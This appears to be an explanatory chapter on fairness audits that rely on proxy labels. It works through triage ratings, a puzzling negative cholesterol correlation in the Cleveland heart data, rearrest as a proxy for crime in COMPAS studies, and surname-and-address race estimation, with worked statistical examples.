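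The ceiling on the correlation is less severe in this database than it could be. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed 389,835 of its visits in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*. Nurses rated 37% as urgent, 56% as moderate and 7% as low. With visits split this way across three levels, a perfect ranking would have a correlation of 0.88.

Independence from the outcome is harder to establish. If the model predicts hospital admission, the nurse's rating may influence who is admitted, because staff who see an urgent rating may treat the patient differently. In the Boston data, 57.5% of visits that ended in admission had an urgent rating, compared with 25.8% of the rest. Much of that difference must reflect real illness, but the records aren't enough to determine how much.

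The ratings also differ by race, as one would expect from the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. Coggan and colleagues matched visits by Black and White patients on main complaint, reported pain, vital signs, means of arrival, time of day and recent hospital visits. The odds of an urgent rating were 24% lower for Black patients (odds ratio 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.78). They were 21% lower for Hispanic patients and 11% lower for Asian patients, and men's odds were 16% higher than women's. Some of these differences could be medically justified, because nurses also respond to things that no database contains, such as how ill someone looks. Coggan and colleagues still warn that models trained on such data could reproduce existing disparities.

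Suppose that 40% of Black patients and 40% of White patients were in fact urgent, and that nurses rated 40% of White patients as urgent. With an odds ratio of 0.76, they would rate about 34% of Black patients as urgent. A model whose scores correctly averaged 0.40 in both groups would have a group gap of zero for White patients and +0.06 for Black patients, so it would seem to favour Black patients slightly. A model that had learned the nurses' error would have a gap of zero for both groups. Both models would be within the 0.10 limit, but the biased one would have the better result.

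## Cholesterol as a measure of need: reading a negative correlation

RISED's most surprising equity result comes from its smallest cohort, 303 heart patients at the Cleveland Clinic. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.633 with the outcome label and −0.383 with cholesterol. If cholesterol is taken as a measure of need, the negative correlation means that patients with greater need tended to get lower scores, which would be much worse than narrowly missing a cutoff.

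*International application of a new probability algorithm for the diagnosis of coronary artery disease* (Detrano, Janosi and colleagues, 1989) used these patients to develop a formula for estimating the probability of heart disease. Each had an angiogram, in which doctors inject dye into the heart's arteries and look for narrowing on X-rays. According to the file's documentation, *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988), a patient has the disease if a major artery has lost more than half its diameter. By that definition, 139 patients had it and 164 didn't.

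Bellibatlu and colleagues trained a model on about 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 61. Its 13 features included age, sex, cholesterol and the results of a stress test. The model worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.867.

They attribute the negative sign to confounding by age. A confounder is a third variable that influences two others and so creates or hides a correlation between them. In their account, older patients had higher scores but lower cholesterol, because they took lipid-lowering drugs.

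### A cause of disease can be a poor measure of it

Cholesterol contributes to heart disease by building up in artery walls over decades. A blood test measures the level on one day, usually late in that process, and doesn't account for smoking, blood pressure and the other causes of artery damage. A patient with ordinary cholesterol and a blocked artery needs a cardiologist more urgently than a patient with high cholesterol and clear arteries.

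In Mhasawade and colleagues' terms, cholesterol is an upstream proxy, and it is biased because men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women with the same cholesterol.

Symptoms also matter a great deal. In *Angiographic prevalence of high-risk coronary artery disease in patient subsets (CASS)* (1981), the most dangerous patterns of narrowing were common among middle-aged patients with definite angina, the chest pain typical of heart disease. Among patients under 60 with nonspecific chest pain, fewer than 5% of men and fewer than 1% of women had these patterns in every decade of age.

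Another RISED cohort has a more suitable blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar. The cohort contains 4,096 people from a 2021–2023 national health survey, and its model predicts whether a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.826 with HbA1c. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly from HbA1c, so a high value is close to being the disease itself, whereas high cholesterol is only one reason someone might develop heart disease.

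Both blood tests were inputs to their models, so using either as a need proxy breaks RISED's rule against using training features that way. The rule matters less for the sign of the cholesterol correlation, because a model can use cholesterol as an input without giving higher scores to people with higher cholesterol.

### Accurate scores with a negative correlation

Suppose a model gives four patients scores that exactly equal their true risk of heart disease:

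| Patient | Cholesterol (mg/dL) | True risk and score |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 240 | 5% |
| Younger | 280 | 10% |
| Older | 180 | 30% |
| Older | 220 | 40% |

Within each age group, the patient with higher cholesterol has the higher risk and the higher score. But the older patients have higher risk and lower cholesterol than the younger ones, so the rank correlation between score and cholesterol across all four patients is −0.6, even though the model has made no mistakes and nobody has been treated unfairly.

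In this example, cholesterol also has a negative correlation with need. The sign can turn negative even without that. Let a be the correlation of the score with need, and b the correlation of need with the proxy. The correlation of the score with the proxy can then be anything between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The score and the proxy can both correlate positively with need and still correlate negatively with each other. Each variable can be drawn as an arrow with one coordinate per patient, equal to that patient's difference from the average. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the score and the proxy have correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with need, their arrows are about 53 and 73 degrees from the need arrow. If they lie on opposite sides of it in the same plane, the angle between them is about 126 degrees, and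 their correlation is about −0.58.

A positive correlation is guaranteed only if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. For positive a and b, that is the same as a² + b² > 1. (Rank correlations obey the same limits, because they are ordinary correlations between ranks.)

| Score with need | Need with proxy | Sum of squares | Possible correlation of score with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.58 to 0.94 |
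| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 | −0.33 to 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | −0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

With a proxy as weak as the one in the first two rows, a score would need a correlation above 0.95 with true need before an auditor could count on it to correlate positively with the proxy. Few clinical models come close to that level.

The two published correlations are 0.633 between score and label and −0.383 between score and cholesterol. By the same formula, the correlation between label and cholesterol could be anywhere from −0.96 to 0.47. The patients with heart disease in the test set may well have had higher cholesterol than the others, even though the score correlates negatively with cholesterol.

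### Could age have produced it?

A confounder can produce a correlation of this size by itself. Suppose age has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and −0.6 with cholesterol, and nothing else connects the two. A patient who is one standard deviation older than average will then tend to be 0.6 standard deviations above average on the score and 0.6 below average on cholesterol. The resulting correlation between score and cholesterol is

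0.6 × −0.6 = −0.36,

which is close to the reported −0.383.

Age could explain the negative correlation between score and cholesterol, but only if age and cholesterol were strongly related. If age were the only link, its correlations with score and cholesterol would have to multiply to −0.383. The score's correlation with age can't exceed 1, so cholesterol's would have to be −0.383 or lower. If the score's correlation with age were a more believable 0.5, cholesterol's would have to be about −0.77.

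The real correlation seems to have the opposite sign. Over all 303 patients, it appears to be about +0.2, meaning that older patients had slightly higher cholesterol. It could be different among the 61 test patients, and it needs checking in the copy of the data that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. But if it holds, age makes the puzzle worse. The partial correlation, which removes the influence of age, is

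(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²)),

where r is the correlation between score and cholesterol, s is the one between score and age, and t is the one between age and cholesterol. With r = −0.383, s = 0.3 and t = 0.2, the result is −0.47. Adjusting for age would take the correlation further from zero.

Sex is a better candidate explanation, at least in direction. Women in the file seem to have had cholesterol about 20 mg/dL higher than men on average, but narrowed arteries less often, so a model that correctly gave men higher scores would tend to give lower scores to people with higher cholesterol. But this effect is too small to explain the negative correlation. Even a score that separated men from women perfectly would have a correlation of only about −0.2 with cholesterol through sex alone.

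### The missing drugs

The drug explanation also fits the dates poorly. Statins, now the most common cholesterol-lowering drugs, weren't available in the United States until regulators approved lovastatin in 1987. The Cleveland patients probably had their angiograms between 1981 and 1984. Even if those dates are wrong, there was less than a year in which any of these patients could have been prescribed a statin, because Aha donated the data in July 1988.

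Older treatments such as niacin, clofibrate and cholestyramine were weaker than statins and harder to tolerate. For the explanation to hold, they would have had to cancel out any rise in cholesterol with age and also push older patients' cholesterol well below that of younger patients.

The data don't show how many patients took these drugs. Aha lists 76 variables in the full version of the file. Five record heart medicines that patients were taking during the stress test (digitalis, beta blockers, nitrates, calcium channel blockers and diuretics), but none of the 76 records a lipid-lowering drug. The full version also includes the year of each angiogram, so readers can at least check the dates.

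Illness can also lower cholesterol without drugs. Doctors may have put the sickest patients on a strict diet, and a recent heart attack can reduce cholesterol for several weeks. In both cases the low reading results from the disease, and a high score for such a patient would be correct.

### Who gets an angiogram

Referral could also create a negative correlation. Suppose half of 100 people have a worrying stress test and half have high cholesterol, with no connection between the two. Then 25 people have both, 25 have only a worrying test, 25 have only high cholesterol and 25 have neither. A clinic sends everyone for an angiogram except the 25 with neither.

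Among the 75 people it sends, half of those with a worrying stress test have high cholesterol, compared with all of those without one. The correlation between the two is −0.5 in this group, but was zero before the referrals. A model that relies mainly on the stress test would give its highest scores to the group with lower cholesterol.

Real referrals are less mechanical, so the effect would be weaker. Still, every patient in the Cleveland data was referred for an angiogram, and the model's features include stress test results. Adjusting for age and sex wouldn't remove this kind of correlation.

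### A small test set

Bellibatlu and colleagues give no confidence interval for either correlation in this cohort, but a standard approximation provides one:

1. Convert the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal, using the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This turns −0.383 into −0.404.
2. Calculate the standard error for a rank correlation, √(1.06 / (n − 3)). With 61 patients it is 0.135.
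3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives −0.669 and −0.139.
4. Convert back. The 95% interval is −0.58 to −0.14.

If the true correlation were zero, a result this far from zero would occur about 3 times in 1,000, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The size of the correlation is still very uncertain. The interval also doesn't account for variation in the model, and with so few patients, a different random split would produce a somewhat different model as well as a different test set. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their results from this cohort as directional only.

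Two common data problems are less likely to explain the negative correlation. Aha codes missing values as −9, which would count as extremely low cholesterol if left in. KEEL's *Heart Disease (Cleveland) data set*, which describes the same data in another repository, gives a cholesterol range of 126 to 564, so the low values don't include any missing readings. The reading of 564 can't distort a rank correlation much either, because it counts only as the highest rank.

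### Which patients have a 1?

A more mundane possibility is that the label was reversed. If 1 meant "no disease" and 0 meant "disease" in the copy of the data used for RISED, higher scores would mean a lower predicted risk of disease. The negative correlation would then mean that patients with a higher predicted risk tended to have higher cholesterol, as a cardiologist would expect.

The other published results can't rule this out. By the formula from the previous section, an AUROC of 0.867 and a prevalence of 46% give a correlation with the label of

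(2 × 0.867 − 1) × √(3 × 0.46 × 0.54) = 0.63.

Swapping the codes changes the prevalence to 54%, which gives the same answer. A model trained on the swapped label would also have essentially the same AUROC and Brier score, so the 0.633 is not evidence that the model gives high scores to sick patients.

Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the outcome as the presence of heart disease, which suggests the normal coding. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, the original public source, also uses 0 for no disease and 1 to 4 for disease. But they downloaded the data from OpenML, a dataset-sharing site that holds more than one version, and they don't say which one they used. *heart-c*, uploaded in 2014 and credited to Janosi, Pfisterer and colleagues, has two classes, while Janosi's *cleveland* (2014) has a numeric outcome. A popular copy on another site, Kaggle, reportedly has the codes reversed.

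Reversed coding would explain why the correlation is negative more easily than why it is so strong. Cholesterol and heart disease seem to be only weakly related in these patients, with a correlation of about +0.1. If the score's true correlation with cholesterol were also +0.1, a sample of 61 would produce a correlation of −0.383 or lower about once in 10,000 tries. With the codes reversed, the true correlation would be −0.1, and the same result would occur about once in 80 tries, which is still unusual. These odds are rough because the score's relationship with cholesterol may differ from the disease's.

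### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, and most of the checks need only the public file:

| Explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed coding | Count the patients with a label of 1 | About 164 of 303, instead of 139 |
| Chance | Score every patient with a model trained on other patients, then use all 303 | The correlation moves close to zero or becomes positive |
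| Confounding by age or sex | Recalculate within narrow age bands, separately for men and women | The correlation nearly disappears within the bands |
| Effects of treatment or illness | Use cholesterol readings from before treatment or any heart attack | The correlation moves close to zero or becomes positive |
| Referral | Repeat the analysis on people not selected for an angiogram | The negative correlation appears only among referred patients |
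| Real misranking | Compare patients with high and low cholesterol at the same score | Those with high cholesterol have more disease |

Counting the labels should come first, because it takes a minute and reversed codes would change the meaning of every later result. Using all 303 patients is nearly as easy and would narrow the interval by more than half, to about −0.48 to −0.28 if the correlation stayed at −0.383.

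The checks for treatment and referral are harder because they require other data. For treatment, the Cleveland Clinic's own records or a cohort that recorded both cholesterol and medication might be enough. For referral, researchers would need another way to find out who had narrowed arteries, since doctors don't perform angiograms on healthy people without a reason.

Real misranking is the only explanation in the table that would make the model dangerous to patients. If the labels aren't reversed, the AUROC limits how severe the misranking could be, since the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 87% of the time, but the model could still rank one kind of patient too low.

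Comparing outcomes at equal scores, with patients grouped by cholesterol level instead of demographics, tests whether the negative correlation reflects a fault in the model. Suppose that among patients with a score of about 0.5, 60% of those with high cholesterol have narrowed arteries, compared with 40% of those with low cholesterol. The score is then too low for the high-cholesterol group, and the correlation reflects a real fault. If the figure is 50% in both groups, the model already accounts properly for cholesterol.

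Even with all 303 patients, this check could reliably detect only gaps of 20 percentage points or more, because dividing them into three score ranges and two cholesterol levels leaves about 50 people in each group.

The original labels allow another test because they also grade the disease. Of the 139 patients with disease, 55 have grade 1, 36 grade 2, 35 grade 3 and 13 grade 4. If a model trained only on whether patients had the disease gives higher scores to sick patients with higher grades, it has learned something about severity. If its scores fall as the grade rises, it is ranking the sickest patients too low, whatever their cholesterol.

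A model that gives cholesterol too little weight could also be unfair to women. If women in this cohort do have higher cholesterol on average, the model will underestimate risk more often in women than in men. An auditor who finds this fault should therefore compare men and women with equal scores next.

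## Arrest as a stand-in for crime: when no better label exists

American courts and parole boards use risk scores to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Reoffending is the construct, but no test can show whether someone has committed a crime since leaving court, as an angiogram can show whether a patient has heart disease. Developers train the scores on rearrest, and auditors check them against it, because rearrest is what the police record.

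The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, the court risk score that Coston tested. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Critics replied that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Both sides treated rearrest as the true measure of reoffending, and newer research often does too. For example, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) measures recidivism as the time from release to rearrest. The label-flipping experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* include COMPAS data and treat the original rearrest labels as unbiased.

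When there is no second label, the auditor can assume a certain amount of error in the existing one and run the fairness check again. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) used this kind of sensitivity analysis in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* to ask how many labels would have to be wrong for the verdict to change.

### Re-running a check with assumed errors

Suppose a score rates 90 people in each of two groups:

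| Rating | A, rearrested | A, not rearrested | B, rearrested | B, not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Low risk | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

In both groups, police rearrest two thirds of the people rated high-risk and one third of those rated low-risk, so the score passes the test of equal outcomes at equal scores. But its error rates differ between the groups. Among people who were not rearrested, the score rated 20% in A and 50% in B as high-risk (the false positive rate). Among people who were rearrested, it rated 50% in A and 20% in B as low-risk (the false negative rate). As with COMPAS, the score is fair by the first test but too harsh on B when judged by its error rates.

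The sensitivity analysis then goes as follows:

1. Assume that police arrest only people who have reoffended, and that they catch every reoffender in B. All the errors are then in A.
2. Choose a number of hidden reoffenders in A, meaning people who committed a new crime without a new arrest. Choosing 10 gives both groups the same rate of reoffending, 50 out of 90.
3. Move these people into the "reoffended" column. Nobody knows how the score rated them, so try every split between high and low risk.
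4. Recalculate the checks.
5. Raise the number until the verdict changes.

If h people are hidden and the score rated h₁ of them high-risk, the new figures for A are

false positive rate = (10 − h₁) / (50 − h),

false negative rate = (20 + h − h₁) / (40 + h),

share of high-risk people who reoffended = (20 + h₁) / 30.

| Ratings of the 10 hidden reoffenders | False positive rate in A (B: 50%) | False negative rate in A (B: 20%) | High-risk people in A who reoffended (B: 67%) |
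|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hidden | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| All low-risk | 25% | 60% | 67% |
| Half low, half high | 13% | 50% | 83% |
| All high-risk | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The gap in false positive rates remains in every row. It would close only if 30 people in A, all rated low-risk, had reoffended without being arrested. Police would then have missed 30 of A's 70 reoffenders, or 43%.

The pass on equal outcomes is much easier to overturn. If differences of up to 5 percentage points count as equal, two hidden reoffenders rated high-risk are enough, because they raise the reoffending rate among A's high-risk group to 22 of 30, or 73%. Any five are enough, whatever their ratings. So the score fails once police have missed 5% to 11% of the reoffenders in A, depending on their ratings, and it then understates A's risk compared with B's.

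If the errors are in B instead, the direction changes. Two hidden reoffenders among B's 30 low-risk people would make the score too lenient on B. The analysis can therefore show how easily a verdict could change, but an auditor needs outside evidence to know in which direction.

### COMPAS and a score from Pennsylvania

For White defendants in the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was 23% and the false negative rate was 48%. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that Black defendants' records were correct but that some White defendants had reoffended without being rearrested. When these hidden reoffenders made up 12% of White defendants, the two groups had equal rates of reoffending. The gaps in error rates between the groups still grew for most ways of splitting the hidden reoffenders between high and low risk. This conflicts with the popular view that the gaps are a by-product of different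 rearrest rates and so should shrink if the groups reoffend equally.

The finding that COMPAS gave equal outcomes at equal scores was less secure. In a regression test, it could fail if 4% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, and 7% could be enough however they were spread across the scores. A second test compared the groups at each of the ten score levels. The finding failed that test with 20 hidden reoffenders if they all had a score of 8, where the groups already differed most. It took 30 when the researchers limited hidden reoffenders to a tenth of the recorded number at each level.

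These are worst cases, because the method looks for the most damaging arrangement of hidden reoffenders. In the paper's simulations, hidden reoffenders were scattered across the scores, and Fogliato and colleagues call their bounds "overly conservative". COMPAS had an AUROC of about 0.69 for White defendants. With 5% hidden, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and with 12% hidden, anywhere from 0.51 (barely better than chance) to 0.84.

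The team also built a score from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. It failed the test of equal outcomes because it overestimated White offenders' risk of rearrest. Police had rearrested 13,552 of the 31,607 White offenders. The score could have passed if another 1,001 had reoffended without being arrested, which would mean police had missed 6.9% of White reoffenders beyond any they missed among Black reoffenders.

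The regression test gave a similar threshold, about 3% of all White offenders. Above about 13%, the sign could reverse, meaning the score might be too lenient on White offenders. An agency that trusted the rearrest label would lower White offenders' scores, widening the racial gap in scores to correct a bias that might not exist.

### Bounds from causal graphs

Fogliato and colleagues derived each formula by hand. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automate this work in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, that links group membership, the true outcome, the recorded label and the model's prediction. The auditor also sets a limit on the share of wrong labels. A solver then searches for the largest and smallest true gaps that fit the graph, the data and that limit. The method can also handle other problems, such as people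 missing from the data.

It reproduced the COMPAS bounds exactly. The researchers then assumed that, among reoffenders in the same group, getting caught is unrelated to the score. This narrows the bounds considerably and fixes the false negative rate at its recorded value. In the example above, half of A's recorded reoffenders had low-risk scores, so half of the hidden ones must have had them too, and the rate stays at 50%. The assumption is doubtful because the chance of arrest depends on the place and the type of crime, and a defendant's record reflects both. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

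They applied the method to 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, in areas such as credit, criminal justice and university admissions. They judged that nine of these use a proxy as the outcome label. On each dataset they trained 18 models, one for each combination of three model types and six fairness criteria. They then calculated how large the true gap could be as the assumed errors increased.

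The selection-rate gap was the most robust, as expected, because it uses no outcome label. Gaps in false positive and false negative rates were more fragile. The most fragile measures compared how often the outcome occurred among people with the same prediction, which is a coarse version of equal outcomes at equal scores. The invented example follows the same order. With 10 people hidden, the false negative rate in A could vary by 20 percentage points, the false positive rate by 25, and the share of high-risk people who reoffended by 33. The order didn't always hold, for example on the law school data.

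Even small errors in the data can hide a large gap between groups. One model, trained on census data to predict high incomes, was required to have equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing from the data, the true gap in error rates could be as large as the measure allows.

Small categories help explain this. In the version of the data described in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, women are 32% of the people and 11% of them have high incomes, so high-earning women are less than 4% of everyone. If the check compares men with women, errors in 5% of the labels could affect every high-earning woman. Real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated, so the result shows the need for evidence on the errors more than it shows anything about this model.

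### Which offenders the police miss

The evidence on arrest as a proxy for crime differs sharply by offence, and the evidence against its fairness is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although police arrested Black people for drug offences at more than twice the rate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did.

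Many researchers consider arrests for violent crimes a much fairer measure. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein argued in 2018 that statistics on these arrests come close to a racially unbiased measure of offending. Supporters point out that the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders, that police are no more likely to arrest Black offenders than others for the violent crimes they know about, and that officers have less discretion when a crime is serious.

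*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests the proxy with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

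Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, Black and White offenders had similar arrest rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police cooperate less, but it isn't possible to tell from the records which explanation is right.

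The gap affects an equity check even if place explains all of it. A score trained on Tennessee's rearrests would tend to underestimate the risk of people like those in Memphis, most of whom are Black. For violent crime, people who reoffend without being rearrested may therefore be disproportionately Black, the opposite of what the COMPAS analysis assumed. Florida wasn't among the 16 states, so this doesn't show which assumption fits Broward County.

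### What surveys add

Police records leave out crimes that nobody reports. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) corrects for these missing crimes with the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a national sample of households about crimes against them and whether the police found out. The paper uses 11,145 incidents from the survey to estimate how likely the police were to hear about different kinds of violent crime, then weights each crime in the police records accordingly. If police hear about half of all robberies of a certain kind, each recorded one counts as two. Thirty arrests for 100 recorded robberies would then mean an arrest rate of 15% instead of 30%.

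| Offence | Known crimes leading to arrest, White offenders | Known crimes leading to arrest, Black offenders | All crimes leading to arrest, White offenders | All crimes leading to arrest, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offences | 24% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 33% | 17% | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 56% | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 50% | 38% | 22% | 18% |

Across the four offences, 21% of crimes by White offenders led to an arrest, compared with 17% of those by Black offenders. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. After adjustment for the circumstances of the crime, a clear difference remained only for robbery, where the odds of arrest were 23% higher for White offenders.

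The two studies differ on assaults against Black victims. The 2021 study found that police were no more likely to arrest White offenders than Black ones, and were less likely to do so for simple assaults. The 2023 study found that police were considerably more likely to arrest White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues had already warned that such estimates can change sign depending on which crimes are sampled.

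These rates are per crime, whereas a rearrest label describes a person, who may have committed several. If each crime had a 21% or 17% chance of leading to arrest, independently of the others, someone who committed five would have a 69% or 61% chance of at least one arrest. The label would therefore miss most people who reoffend once but include most who reoffend often. Police data can't show how many people are in each group, because they don't link incidents involving the same offender.

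Surveys of offenders can help here, because they ask the same person about both crimes and arrests. Fogliato and colleagues review two such surveys, one of jail inmates in the 1970s and one of young people with serious offences in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Both found no racial difference in the likelihood of arrest for violent crime, but neither sample resembles the general population of defendants.

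In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue, contrary to Beck and Blumstein, that rearrest data magnify racial disparities and that there are data on who gets arrested but no reliable data on who commits crimes. The second claim is largely true of drug offences, which have no victim to survey, and of many property crimes, where nobody sees the offender.

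In the areas the 2023 study covered, police records of violent crime were close to what victims' reports imply. The study estimated that White offenders committed 61% of these crimes, compared with 59% in police records. Victims can misjudge an offender's race, but their reports don't depend on an officer's decision to make an arrest.

COMPAS researchers can't simply accept or reject arrest as a stand-in for crime, because a general rearrest label mixes all these offences, and most arrests are for less serious ones. Validating on violent rearrests alone would avoid the worst of the distortion from drug arrests, but it would still underestimate the risk of people who commit sex offences, since only about one in twenty of those crimes leads to an arrest.

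### Better at predicting arrest, worse at predicting crime

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a feature to a model can improve its predictions of arrest and make its predictions of offending worse. Developers usually include every available feature because they assume a useless one does no harm.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of all crimes in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. Two people, one from each, have three past arrests. The first has probably committed 6 crimes and the second 12. Suppose that people in both places average 4 crimes a year, and that someone's number next year will fall halfway between their past number and that average:

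| Neighbourhood | Past arrests | Past crimes | Crimes next year | Arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lightly policed | 3 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. When neighbourhood is added as an input, the model ranks the first person higher, which is the correct order for predicting arrests but the wrong one for predicting crimes.

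This example also weakens a common defence of such scores. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that evaluators have declared many rearrest tools objective because people with the same age, gender and arrest record get the same prediction. In this example, the same arrest record represents twice as many crimes in one neighbourhood as in the other.

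The general result compares a model's average squared error on the true outcome with and without the extra feature:

error with the feature − error without it = V − 2C.

V is how much the feature makes predictions vary among people who are alike on all the other features. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people. The feature helps only if C is greater than half of V. Since V can't be negative, any feature that changes the predictions makes them worse if C is zero or negative.

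Developers should therefore leave out a single feature with a linear effect on the prediction if, among otherwise similar people, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the usual advice that more information helps generally holds.

Only one of the two correlations is in the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, with real rearrests but simulated offending. Their smaller model used age and past arrests, and the larger one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The smaller model predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in those areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. The larger model predicted it better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently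 more likely to reoffend, and arrest records can't be used to determine which assumption is correct.

The care-management data contain a measure closer to the true outcome, so the researchers could test the idea there without a simulation. They trained two models to predict spending. The larger used 150 features, including past spending and demographics such as race. The smaller used 128 features that described only current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and selected more Black patients.

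Removing a feature won't always benefit the disadvantaged group. In Tennessee, a model that included the city would probably give lower scores in Memphis, where arrests are rarer. Leaving the city out might predict assaults better, but it would raise the scores of defendants there, who are mostly Black.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply similar reasoning to fairness constraints, which limit how much a model's predictions may differ between groups. Critics say these constraints endanger the public by making scores less accurate, but they measure accuracy against rearrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that if rearrest is biased, a constraint could make a score worse at predicting rearrest but equally good, or even better, at predicting actual crime. This is possible for the same reason that dropping a feature can help. Whether it happens depends on the errors in the label, and for violent crime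 the evidence on arrests gives little reason to expect it.

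## Estimating race from names and addresses in fairness audits

Federal law generally stops American lenders from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates by race therefore knows which applications were approved but has to estimate each applicant's race. The proxy here stands for the group, whereas in COMPAS studies it stands for the outcome, because researchers know each defendant's race but not who committed new crimes.

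### From a surname and an address to a probability

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the 2000s. For each racial group, it multiplies two numbers:

- the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group
- the share of the whole group that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood.

By Bayes' rule, dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the probability that the applicant belongs to that group.

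Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The address raises the probability from 40% because Black Americans are three times as likely as White Americans to live there, which can be true even if most of the residents are White.

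A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

Multiplying the surname and address probabilities is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) gives a counterexample: Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Relatives who share a surname also often live near each other. The census surname data leave out many minority surnames because they include only surnames shared by at least 100 people, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

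### Labelling and weighting

An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. Labelling assigns each applicant to the most likely group and treats that as the applicant's actual race. Some auditors also exclude applicants whose highest probability is below a threshold, such as 80%. Weighting splits each applicant between the groups by probability, so the applicant above counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one.

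Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out why these methods give wrong answers. One of their examples has two neighbourhoods, and the auditor estimates race from address alone:

| Neighbourhood | Applicants from A | Approved | Applicants from B | Approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 | 70% | 30 | 80% | 73% |
| Low-income | 30 | 20% | 70 | 30% | 27% |

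The lender approves 55% of applicants from A and 45% of those from B, a selection-rate gap of 10 percentage points. Labelling everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income one as B gives rates of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. Weighting gives 59% and 41%, a gap of 18 points.

Weighting's only source of error is its assumption that neighbours from different groups have the same approval rate. Here, applicants from B are approved more often than their neighbours from A, so weighting overstates A's advantage. It would understate that advantage if applicants from A were approved more often than their neighbours from B.

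Labelling leaves out the same differences between neighbours, and it also makes differences between neighbourhoods look like differences between groups. It counts the 30 applicants from A in the low-income neighbourhood as B, which lowers B's apparent approval rate, and the 30 from B in the high-income neighbourhood as A, which raises A's.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's race. The public file has no surnames, so they estimated race from the neighbourhood alone. Labelling overstated White applicants' advantage over Black and Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated it. Weighting understates the gap when White applicants have higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which was true in the areas where most people lived.

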